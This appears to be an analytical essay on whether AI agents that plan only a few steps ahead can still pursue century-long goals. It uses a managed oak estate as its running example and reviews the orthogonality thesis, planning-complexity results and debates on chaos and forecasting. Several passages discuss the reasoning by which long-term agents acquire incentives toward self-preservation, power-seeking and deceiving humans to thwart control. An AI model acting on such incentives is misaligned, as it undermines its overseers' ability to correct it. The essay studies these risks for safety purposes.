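# Long-term goals in agents that can plan only a short way ahead

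## The argument from limited planning, and the reply to it

An agent that chooses its actions by working out their consequences has to stop somewhere, because each further step takes time and computation. Some people who think about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that an agent that can plan only a short way ahead will act as if it had only short-term goals, and so will be safer than one working towards some outcome in the next century. The reply is that how far ahead an agent plans is separate from how distant its goals are, and that an agent can work towards a distant goal without planning all the way to it. Words such as "short-sighted" and "horizon" can refer to either, so it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

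### Terms, and an estate with oaks

Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, uses the standard definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Thermostats meet this definition, so it is little help in deciding whether a system has goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, offers an informal test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.

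Suppose an agent manages an estate, and its final goal is to have as many living oaks as possible there in 100 years. Each day the agent can choose between exactly two actions. One day it can plant acorns or mend the deer fence, and another day it can sell timber or leave it standing. If it mends the fence, it does so because deer eat saplings, not because it values the fence for its own sake.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. "Mend the fence whenever deer have got through it" is part of a policy. A policy need not involve visible deliberation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts agents that consider different paths before they act with agents that rely on learned behaviour, such as a chess-playing neural network that proposes a move instantly. The paper describes relying on learned behaviour as a form of implicit planning.

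A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step and that scores how well things are going. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to find a policy that maximizes reward over the long run. Such a policy may include moves that look bad in the short run, like sacrificing a queen in chess. Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward. For the estate, the reward could be zero every day for a century until the last day, when it would equal the number of living oaks.

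Designers often add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 (usually written γ) that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The agent then maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. The closer γ is to 0, the less distant rewards count, until little besides the immediate reward matters. The discount factor is part of the agent's goal. It sets how much the far future counts and doesn't affect how well the agent can foresee it. The oak goal, as stated, has no discount.

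The goal horizon is how far into the future an agent's final goal counts outcomes, and for the estate it is 100 years. The planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent works out the consequences of its actions before choosing, and for the estate it might be three days. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, uses one term, "planning horizon", for how far an agent looks into the future, and calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". Its example is a dog, which will turn round and run for a reward when somebody calls it but plausibly does not act for goals some months off, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year. The dog may be unable to work out what leads to a reward in the spring (a short planning depth), it may not care about the spring (a short goal horizon), or both, and these look alike from the outside.

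A bounded agent is one with limited computation, memory and knowledge, so it settles for the best action it can find within those limits. *Agent Design Space* argues that the limits matter even for fast machines, because it may be of little use to spend ten minutes working out what the best action was ten minutes ago.

### The orthogonality thesis and its small print

Can an agent with a planning depth of three days have a goal horizon of 100 years? This is a special case of a wider question, whether an agent's intelligence limits the final goals it can have. Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis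 is about which agents are possible, not how likely people are to build them.

Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares in the normal way about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. The man would rather face great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Perhaps this is irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be a superb planner, so which times an agent cares about is separate from how well it plans. The estate example is the opposite case, in which a weak planner has a simple concern for one future date.

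The thesis applies to weak planners only with qualifications. Bostrom grants that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these take up memory. He adds that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be integrated with its decision process, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. An agent may even have reason to discard part of its goal if that part is too unlikely to make a difference to be worth storing. Bostrom treats the limits on memory and processing as weak constraints, which is reasonable for a superintelligence, but they matter more for a bounded agent. If an agent stores a sentence about oaks in a file but never uses it in the daily choice between planting and fencing, the sentence is not a goal of that agent in any useful sense.

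Armstrong even concedes that the thesis, taken literally, is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence (such as a goal of becoming much less efficient) and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. His examples of the second kind are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and a goal that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. The second exclusion does not cover the oaks, because the agent can look up its goal in an instant, even though the outcome on the estate takes a century to arrive.

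In his restricted version, Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity. He argues only for highly intelligent agents because, as he puts it, one can always make an agent stupider. That step needs care here, because making the estate's manager less able to plan leaves the wording of its goal intact, and the dispute is over whether the goal still shows in what the manager does.

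*Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for any tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. To support the thesis, Yudkowsky imagines aliens paying humans a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or which policy would produce many, so an agent that pursued paperclips for their own sake could do this at least as well. If the aliens instead paid for making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero, nobody would know how to earn the money, even though that goal is short to write down.

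Under the strong form of the thesis, an agent whose final goal is to have more oaks on the estate in 100 years could work out how to get them at least as well as an equally able person who was paid to do so. The thesis leaves open how well that is. The term "tractability" covers all the difficulty of looking ahead, so a person can accept the thesis in full and still hold that an agent with three days of lookahead will be unable to pursue a goal set a century away.

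The thesis also does not cover every design. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable variant of an idealised reward-maximising agent. Its designers can give it only goals that are functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily change it to pursue goals about the outside world. The entry also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain tractable goals would stay stable in powerful bounded systems, for instance because designers can supervise only goals defined directly on sensory data, which would rule out a goal about the number of oaks in 100 years.

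### The argument

With the terms fixed, the argument for the safety of bounded agents has four premises.

1. The cost of planning rises steeply with the distance planned.
2. A bounded agent therefore plans only a short way ahead.
3. An agent that plans only a short way ahead acts as if it had only short-term goals.
4. An agent that acts as if it had only short-term goals has little reason to gather power or to resist correction.

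So bounded agents are safer.

The first two premises are that possible sequences of actions multiply with every step added, and that an agent with a fixed amount of computation can therefore plan only so far ahead. The third connects limited planning to goals. For example, the manager might spend Monday working out every course of action up to Wednesday night. All of these courses end almost a century before the date its goal is about, and an oak planted on Monday will hardly have grown by Wednesday. If the manager compares the courses only by what happens within them, it cannot use the number of oaks in year 100 to choose between them. It must choose by something that does show up by Wednesday, or at random. Its long-term goal would then have no effect on what it does. This condition is called effective myopia. An agent in this condition acts as one with only short-term goals would, because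 its planning is limited, whatever its final goal is.

Premise 4 depends on why an agent would want power or survival. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including survival and resources. Bostrom's explanation of self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent has a reason to stay around because it can then do more for the goal. If the goal extends only to Wednesday night, most of that reason disappears. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) likewise attribute the incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control to long-term planning agents generally, and they propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable ones. However, they claim that long-term planning makes agents dangerous, and the argument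 here needs the further claim that agents without it are relatively safe.

Osogami comes closer to that converse. He argues that single actions are harmless under normal conditions and that combinations of a few may still carry low risk, but that nobody can be certain about sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. In the simplest form of his proposal, regulators would let an agent act on its own for T consecutive steps once they knew that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very low risk. This limits how many actions an agent takes on its own, which is different from limiting how far ahead it plans, since an agent that plans one day ahead can still run unattended for years.

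Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that the real world is so chaotic that, beyond a certain point in the future, even sophisticated agents predict no better than simple rules of thumb do, so superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, more like engineers than chief executives, and they say that such systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", including taking over the world. But this argument starts from systems whose goals are already short-term, so it doesn't need premise 3, which concerns an agent whose final goal may be arbitrarily distant.

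Effective myopia differs in the same way from myopia by design, in which developers deliberately make an agent's objective or training short-sighted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one such training method, in which no update to the agent depends on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. The four premises require no such intervention, because on this argument safety is a by-product of the agent's limits.

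The conclusion is also only that an agent with a short planning horizon is less dangerous than one that plans further ahead, not that it is safe. It may still do harm within the period it can plan for, and Barak and Edelman accept that short-term systems bring many risks.

### The reply

The reply grants premises 1 and 2, at least for the sake of argument, and attacks the third.

- (a) A goal about the far future is cheap to state. "As many living oaks as possible in 100 years" is no longer than the same phrase with "by Wednesday" at the end.
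- (b) An agent can pursue such a goal through short-term proxies, that is, through things it can measure soon and that tend to serve the later goal.
- (c) An agent that chooses between short plans by means of these proxies is acting on its far-off goal, though none of its plans reaches that far.

So premise 3 fails, and the argument loses its route from limited planning to safety.

The estate manager still works out consequences only as far as Wednesday night. One course of action ends with a row of new saplings behind a sound fence, another with the saplings unplanted and a gap in the fence. Neither outcome includes the oaks of year 100, but the manager can choose between them by giving each a value estimate, an estimate of how well its goal will be served from that situation onwards, and picking the course with the higher estimate. It can also set itself a subgoal, such as planting the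 north slope before winter, or save money to buy land and fencing later. To do any of this, it needs some knowledge of what usually happens to saplings, but not a day-by-day forecast of the century.

Arbital illustrates (b) with the example of fetching milk from the refrigerator, arguing that fetching it in order to drink it is not vastly harder than fetching it for its own sake. If that holds generally, an agent with a distant final goal can pursue a nearby means to it about as easily as an agent whose final goal is the nearby thing itself. The two agents differ when circumstances change. If the saplings turn out to have a disease that kills them at forty years, a manager whose final goal is planting saplings has no reason to stop, but one whose final goal is oaks in 100 years does, provided that it learns of the disease and revises its estimates.

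*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, adds two considerations. First, planning may be hard to rule out, because a neural network trained to estimate a policy or the value of situations can come to plan internally, without a separate search procedure. An observer who looked only at the explicit search would then underestimate how far ahead the system plans. Second, even a system that cannot plan at all can be instrumentally rational to some degree, and behaviour guided by rules of thumb may be rational enough to produce excessive power-seeking. This bears directly on the safety conclusion, since a rule of thumb such as "more land is better" involves no lookahead.

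Points (a) to (c) of the reply do not imply that bounded agents usually have far-off goals, or that their proxies are any good; a manager with worthless value estimates might act aimlessly. Nor would the failure of premise 3 by itself make bounded agents dangerous. The two sides disagree about how the manager evaluates the situation on Wednesday night, when its planning has run out. If it counts only what has happened by then, its goal for the year 100 does not affect what it does. If it estimates what that situation is worth for the oaks, the goal affects what it does every day, and how strongly depends on how good the estimate is.

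## What it costs to plan far ahead

The first two premises are that planning further ahead takes steeply more computation, and that a bounded agent therefore plans only a short way ahead. Counting the possible plans seems to establish both. The manager of the estate has two possible actions each day, which makes 8 possible plans for three days, 1,024 for ten days and about 10^30 for a hundred days. For the whole century, the number of plans has about 11,000 digits. The plans form a search tree in which every branch forks once a day, and exhaustive search means following every branch to its end.

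Suppose the manager is a computer that can check a billion plans a second. In one day it can check every plan for the next 46 days, but checking every plan for the next 100 days would take about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only 56 days ahead after a day of computing, because ten more days multiply the number of plans by 1,024. Chance makes the number of branches grow even faster. If each day can turn out wet or dry and the manager has to allow for both, the number of branches quadruples every day and passes a million in ten days.

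### The worst case

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for some tasks no planning method can skip much of the tree that exhaustive search covers. Their theorem applies to deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A task lasts T steps, with A possible actions at each, and every attempt begins from the same starting point. The learner has to find out by trying what the actions do and which of them earn rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues count the steps of experience it needs to have at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

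One algorithm needs at most T × ⌈A^T/2⌉ steps for any such task (the brackets mean rounding up). Every algorithm needs at least T × (⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps for some task. With two actions (A = 2) and ten days (T = 10), the two figures are 5,120 and 5,110, so no algorithm can do much better than this one in the worst case. With a hundred days, both figures are about 6 × 10^31.

The proof relies on a task in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. This is like a combination lock that gives no hint when some of the digits are right, so the learner may have to try almost every combination. The estate is different because more than one sequence of daily choices can lead to oaks, and the manager can see the effects of small mistakes. If it mends the fence a day late, for example, it can see that it has lost a few saplings.

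The theorem is also about learning by trial, whereas premise 1 is about working out consequences in advance. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) come closer to premise 1 in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a task in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. A state describes everything about the situation that matters for the task. Kearns and colleagues assume that the planner has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a next state drawn at random with the right probabilities.

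From the current state, the planner tries each action C times in the simulator. It does the same from each resulting state, down to a depth of H steps, where it gives every state a value of zero. Then it works back up, and at each state it averages the values of the C sampled next states for each action, adds the immediate reward and keeps the value of the better action. At the current state, it takes the action with the higher value, and it repeats the procedure at the next step.

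With k actions, C sampled outcomes per action and a planning depth of H, each decision takes on the order of (kC)^H computation. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states, so the method works even when there are infinitely many. It can come within any chosen margin of the best achievable value while examining a vanishingly small fraction of the full tree. But the computation grows exponentially with H, and Kearns and colleagues show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

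The horizon H depends on the discount factor and on how close to optimal the plan must be. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, rewards more than 44 days away can contribute less than 1% of the maximum possible total, so the planner can stop there if an error of that size from ignoring later rewards is acceptable. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to look 459 days ahead. Even at 44 days, the bottom layer of the tree would have about 10^34 states with two actions and only three samples of each (far fewer than the proof requires).

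The proof also requires rewards with a known upper limit and a discount factor below 1. The oak goal has no discount, so the result does not apply to it directly, and the same kind of tree would have to be about 36,500 levels deep for that goal. Sampling also does not help when nothing is left to chance, because each action then leads to only one next state and the method becomes ordinary search.

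### When a long plan is cheap

These results are about the worst case, or about a planner that may assume almost nothing about its task, so they support premise 1 less than they seem to. Suppose instead that the manager describes the estate by three things: whether the fence is sound, how many saplings there are (in 50 bands) and how much money it has (in 10 bands). That makes 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 possible states. Suppose the manager also knows which state follows from each action.

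It can then work backwards from the last day of the century. For that day, it writes down how many oaks each of the 1,000 states is worth. For each earlier day, back to the present, it takes each state in turn, looks up where each of the two actions leads, and writes down the better action and its value. Each day takes 2,000 lookups, so the century takes about 73 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. The result is the best action for every state on every day for 100 years.

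Dynamic programming takes relatively little computation because an enormous number of plans lead to the same state, and the planner has to work out the future from that state only once. Kearns and colleagues contrast their method with value iteration, a form of dynamic programming whose running time grows linearly with both the number of states and the horizon, which is the number of steps planned ahead. If chance plays a part, the planner has to average over possible next states at each step. This takes more computation, but the total still grows only linearly with the horizon.

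Learning by trial can also take little experience when a task has few states. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in a deterministic task with S states, an existing algorithm called R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps of experience. For the 1,000-state estate over 100 days, that is 200,000 steps, compared with 6 × 10^31 in the worst case. The two figures are consistent because a task as hard as the combination lock must have at least 10^29 states for 100 days. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade (2020) ask whether learning over long horizons is harder at all, which is a reasonable question when there are few states.

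But there are rarely only a few states. If the manager wants to keep track of 100 plots of land, each either planted or bare, there are 2^100 states, or about the 10^30 from the start of this section. Planning then takes so much computation because the description is detailed, rather than because the manager is looking far ahead. A manager can avoid this by using a coarse description, but then its plan is only as good as the description. If the saplings' survival depends on how many deer live in the neighbour's wood, and the description leaves this out, the values the manager calculates will be exact for the estate as described but can be wrong for the real one.

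In some tasks with many states, an agent can safely ignore most of the future. Laidlaw and colleagues review work that defines a planning window, the number of steps W that an agent must consider to choose well. For deterministic tasks, this gives a bound of T² × A^W, where T is the length of the task and A is the number of actions available at each step. The bound grows exponentially only with the window. For a 100-day task with two possible actions a day and a 10-day window, it is about 10 million. Their own measure, the effective horizon, also replaces T in the exponent with a number that is often much smaller. A standard learning algorithm found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of their 155 benchmark tasks, some of which lasted up to 200 steps.

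Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of a task that limit how much an agent with an accurate model loses by planning less far ahead than its goal extends. Some depend only on the rewards and others only on how states follow one another. On the estate, a short plan would probably do little harm where mistakes are easy to undo, as with the fence, and more harm where they are not, as with felling a 200-year-old oak.

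### Errors in the model

So far the planner has had a correct model of the estate, but real agents estimate their models from experience, and small errors compound. If a manager's forecast of the number of saplings overshoots by a further 1% each day, it will be 2.7 times the true number after 100 days and nearly 38 times after a year. Past some point, an agent may do better not to plan further ahead, even if doing so takes no extra computation.

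Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this by separating two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the task and sets how much later rewards really count. The guidance discount is a planner setting that determines how much weight the planner gives later rewards when computing a policy. By a common rule of thumb, a discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a guidance discount of 0.9 means planning about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100.

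They generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions each. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each task they made 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). From each data set they estimated a model and computed the policy that was best in that model for a given guidance discount. They then scored the policy in the true task with an evaluation discount of 0.99, so that even policies planned over a short horizon were judged on long-run performance.

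The best guidance discount was often below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. The pattern is clearest in a version that sampled every action in every state between 2 and 20 times. As the guidance discount rose, policies got steadily better when judged by the estimated model, but their loss on the true task fell at first and then rose. With more data, the lowest loss came with longer planning.

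Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the familiar problem in statistics of a model that fits the accidents of its data. If the guidance discount is zero and no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward in any state, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the planner believes about what leads to what. As the discount rises, more and more policies could turn out to be optimal, so the planner has more ways to be misled by its data. They also prove an upper limit on the loss, for non-negative rewards that the planner knows exactly and a model estimated from n samples of each action in each state. It is the sum of two terms:

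- The loss from planning too short is at most R × (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward, γₑ the evaluation discount and γ the guidance discount. It falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ.
- The loss from the faulty model is at most 2R / (1 − γ)² times a factor that shrinks with n and grows with the number of policies that could be optimal. When γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the part in front of that factor becomes 100 times larger.

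An intermediate guidance discount will usually give the smallest sum. For premise 2, this means an agent can have good reason to plan only a short way even with unlimited computation. But the reason weakens as the agent learns, and the experiments are small. In tasks where every action can send the agent to any of half the possible states, the effects of a choice probably fade fast, so there was little to gain from looking far ahead. Short planning would probably do more harm on an estate, where felling an oak can't be undone.

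An agent also doesn't need to plan equally far in every situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the planning horizon for each state according to how much error the model accumulates around it. The agent learns these errors from experience along with everything else. In the paper's experiments, it learned significantly more efficiently than the baselines, both with and without a model. A manager that worked this way might plan months ahead for the fence, which it understands well, and only days ahead for a new disease among the saplings.

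### What nobody can predict

Barak and Edelman base their claim of diminishing returns on chaos, which more data cannot remove, though it can correct a faulty model. Their main example is the weather. Better technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still drops sharply with each day ahead, and heavy computation helps only for periods of days to weeks. For later dates, a forecaster can do about as well by quoting the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting is similar. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, who advises spending effort on questions of medium difficulty because simple rules are enough for the easy ones and no method can answer the hardest.

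The estate manager needs to know roughly how much rain falls in a decade and how fast oaks grow. Both are much easier to predict than the weather on a given day in forty years. The argument above seems right about that day's weather, but the manager has little use for such a forecast.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in the LessWrong comments on Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that the mathematics of chaos shows that information about the starting point disappears in systems that stay within fixed limits. She said that resources and technology have no such limits on any scale that matters soon, and that economic growth has long followed a trend without settling down. Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is just noise over the long run. Complex strategies are more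 sensitive to noise, so, he said, simple ones win in the end. Kosoy replied that processes run on many timescales, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

Barak's answer is plausible, and it supports premise 2 for detailed plans. The manager has no reason to decide now what it will do on a particular Thursday in year 60. But Barak also allows that simple rules can predict some things far ahead, and a manager could use such rules to aim for oaks in year 100. Returns in power also need not diminish just because returns in accuracy do. Another commenter pointed out that a small gain in foresight can be worth a lot against a rival, as when one army can forecast the weather a day further ahead than the other.

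### The scores of Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman also cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's cognitive scores on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and those of firms with 10 to 24 employees about 0.4. Doctors scored 1.2 above, economists 1, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Yet the heads of the large firms earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average. They conclude that this skill matters most at medium-length horizons, in work like engineering, law and medicine.

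Paul Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay. He argued that the scores don't show that cognitive ability matters little to an executive's performance, let alone to long-term planning. Competent chief executives are quite clever, even if they don't have the very highest scores. Different cognitive abilities correlate only modestly, so the people who are best at one will mostly not be best at another. Executives also draw on much experience that no test measures, and firms don't always choose the person who would do the job best. If anything, he thought, chief executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies suggest that their abilities have large effects.

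The figures partly support him. Scores rise steadily with firm size, and the heads of the largest firms score only 0.05 standard deviations below lawyers and judges. One commenter cited another study of the Swedish data, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which found that cognitive ability rises with both the size of a chief executive's company and his pay, though not very strongly. Another commenter observed that if a job requires charisma and luck as well as intelligence, the few people who have all three will rarely be the most intelligent, even if more intelligence would always help.

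Barak and Edelman anticipated the reply that firms might be hiring the wrong people, and thought this unlikely given how much firms pay. But in the discussion Edelman, speaking for himself, agreed that the point about executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy is very hard to find, which was a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. The scores probably provide almost no evidence here, because they compare people within a narrow range of ability and do not measure how far ahead anyone plans.

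### Learning from a reward at the end

Barak and Edelman also argue that long horizons make training harder. If a system is rewarded only after a sequence of H actions, and each action carries some risk of a dead end from which no reward is possible, the chance of getting any useful signal falls exponentially with H. If the risk is 1% a day, the manager has a 37% chance of reaching day 100 without hitting a dead end. Its chance of reaching the end of the century is about 1 in 10^159, so it would in effect never see an oak counted.

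One partial explanation for the success of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, is that these games avoid the difficulty of planning far ahead. The rules allow only a limited number of moves, and the program can return to a position and try something else. Someone managing an actual estate for a century can't go back and try again.

The argument depends on the reward coming only at the end. A manager that also gets credit for live saplings each spring can learn from every year, provided that saplings are a good guide to oaks. Christiano accepted that long horizons make it harder for AI systems to learn complex skills that people can judge only by distant results, but he did not think this was a strong argument against their pursuing distant goals, or against simple behaviour that serves those goals. He argued that short-term training can teach a system a lot about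 how the world works over long periods. His example was language models, which learn a fair amount about slower developments by predicting the next word. He thought most long-term planning was short-term thinking applied to questions about the distant future, but he left open whether work such as forming new concepts needs longer horizons in training.

So the falling signal limits what an agent can learn from distant outcomes alone, but not how far ahead it can plan with a model it learned in some other way.

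### How much of the two premises stands

Premise 1 is true of exhaustive search and of any method that must handle every possible task, but it is false when the agent has a good model with few states, because the computation then grows only in proportion to the distance. It would be more accurate to say that planning far ahead *in detail* takes a lot of computation unless the task has structure the agent can exploit. Most tasks outside games and textbooks have far too many states for a complete table, but many have such structure, so how steeply the computation grows has to be worked out case by case.

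Premise 2 has support beyond premise 1. An agent with plenty of computation may still do best to plan only a short way ahead if its model is poor or the details of the future are chaotic. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for detailed plans, and we can reasonably expect a bounded agent's day-by-day planning to stop long before the year 100. But the same agent may also have a coarse model, with a handful of states and steps of ten years, in which planning to the end of the century takes almost no computation. Its planning depth would then be three days in the detailed model and a hundred years in the coarse one. The argument for safety works only if the agent has no usable coarse model of this kind, and the amount of computation that search takes doesn't guarantee that.

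## What it costs to state a far-off goal

Point (a) of the reply to the safety argument is that a goal about the far future can be stated briefly, however much computation it would take to plan that far ahead. Whether this is true depends on what "stating" a goal means, because an agent can carry a goal in at least three forms, which can differ greatly in size.

### Three ways to carry a goal

A criterion is a rule for judging outcomes, such as "count the living oaks on the last day". An agent can also represent its goal as an estimate of the value of each situation it might meet, or as a policy, which need not refer to oaks.

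Checkmate in chess can be defined in a few lines as a position where the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. A full set of values would mark every position as won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and a perfect policy would give the best move in each. Nobody has written down either. Computers have calculated the values for endings with up to seven pieces, and the tables for the seven-piece endings alone cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. A game starts with 32 pieces, and chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 possible positions. Some of the seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, but the definition of checkmate is the same for them as for a win in one move.

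Nobody can write down a perfect policy that gives an answer in reasonable time, which is the only kind a bounded agent can use. The instruction "Follow every line of play to the end, then work back to the best move" does, in a sense, describe perfect play, and it would fit on a page together with the rules, but no computer could finish the calculation.

In the simplified estate with 1,000 possible states, a complete policy has an action for every state on each day until the target date. That takes 30,000 entries if the target date is day 30 and 36.5 million if it is 100 years away, while only the date in the criterion changes. A policy can also be short, and "mend the fence if it is broken, otherwise plant" might do almost as well as the full table. But whether a good short policy exists depends on the task, whereas the criterion "count the oaks" is just as short however hard oaks are to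 grow.

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour.

### Checking an outcome and finding the actions

Several proofs show how much harder it can be to find the actions that lead to an outcome than to check the outcome. They measure the difficulty of a computation by the size of the circuit, a fixed network of simple logic gates, needed to perform it. A circuit with few layers is a rough model of a neural network with few layers.

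Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that works like a row of lamps. Each action flips two lamps, and the agent gets a reward when all are off. A small circuit with few layers can check for the reward, and another can work out what an action does. The value of a situation depends on whether the number of lit lamps is even, because flipping two lamps never turns an odd number into an even one. As the row gets longer, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute this only if its size grows exponentially. The gap is less serious than it sounds, since an ordinary program can count the lamps, and a good policy is also easy (switch off any two that are lit). But Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robots, where their approximations of the best achievable values had consistently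 larger errors than those of the rewards or the effects of actions.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a wider gap. Their agent faces a list of conditions on a set of yes-or-no variables, and each condition can be met in three ways. On its first move the agent can give up and earn 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if they meet every condition and nothing if they don't. Checking a finished answer only requires going down the list. But the best first move depends on whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Deciding that is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Both the best policy and the best values are therefore hard to compute at the start. At the last step the value is just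 the reward, so it is as easy to compute as the criterion. The difficulty comes from the steps in between, so moving an outcome further off can make values harder to estimate even though the criterion stays the same.

Values can also be hard to compute even when a good policy is simple. In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent works out the output of a logic circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward if the final output is 1. The agent can act well by following a simple rule, but predicting the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit. Similarly, planting and fencing may be right on most days even if the manager has little idea how many oaks will result.

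A goal that is short to state may have no good policy that is short enough to store. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, proves this for a family of tasks, given a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. The tasks have compact descriptions, two actions and a reward that depends on a single component of the state. As they get larger, no circuit of manageable size can hold a policy that earns even a modest fraction of the best possible reward, so even an agent with unlimited time to prepare couldn't store such a policy in a usable form. In many other puzzles, the solution is hard to find but short to write down. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but a finished colouring takes only one colour per point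 to record. Allender and colleagues built their tasks for the proof, and there is no particular reason to think that the estate resembles them.

### The date and the discount factor

Writing down a whole number N takes about log₂ N bits, so 30 takes about 5 bits and 36,500 about 15. Moving the target date from day 30 to day 36,500, about a century away, therefore adds about 10 bits to the goal, slightly more than one letter of ordinary computer text. Each further doubling of the horizon adds one bit. But if the agent chooses between two actions each day, each extra day doubles the number of possible plans, and writing out a single plan for the century takes 36,500 bits.

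A goal may not need a date. "As many living oaks as possible at all times" is shorter than either dated version, and someone who wants a short goal horizon has to add a time limit.

A designer who uses a discount factor also sets the horizon with one number. The table shows how much weight a reward keeps after a delay.

| Daily discount factor | After 30 days | After 1 year | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
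| 0.9 | 4% | 2 × 10^−17 | about 10^−1,670 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 3% | about 10^−159 |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 96% | 3% |
| 0.99998 | 99.9% | 99% | 48% |

With a daily discount factor of about 0.99998, a reward 100 years away keeps roughly half its weight. With a factor of 0.9, it keeps practically none. Writing the first factor takes four more digits than writing the second, or about 13 bits.

The discount matters only if nearer rewards compete with the distant one. If the manager's only reward is the number of oaks on the last day, discounting multiplies every plan's score by the same tiny number and leaves the plans in the same order. (In practice, a computer using standard arithmetic would round 10^−1,670 to zero, so every plan would score the same.) Suppose the manager also gets a reward of 1 for each load of timber it sells, and each oak on the last day is worth 1. With a factor of 0.9, selling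 one load today outweighs any number of oaks that could fit on the Earth, while with 0.99998 it is worth only about two oaks.

The discussion so far covers only writing the discount factor down, not planning with it. The tree-building planner of Kearns and colleagues had to look 44 days ahead with a factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.99998, it would have to look about 230,000 days ahead, or 630 years.

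### Pointing to oaks, and goals nobody can check

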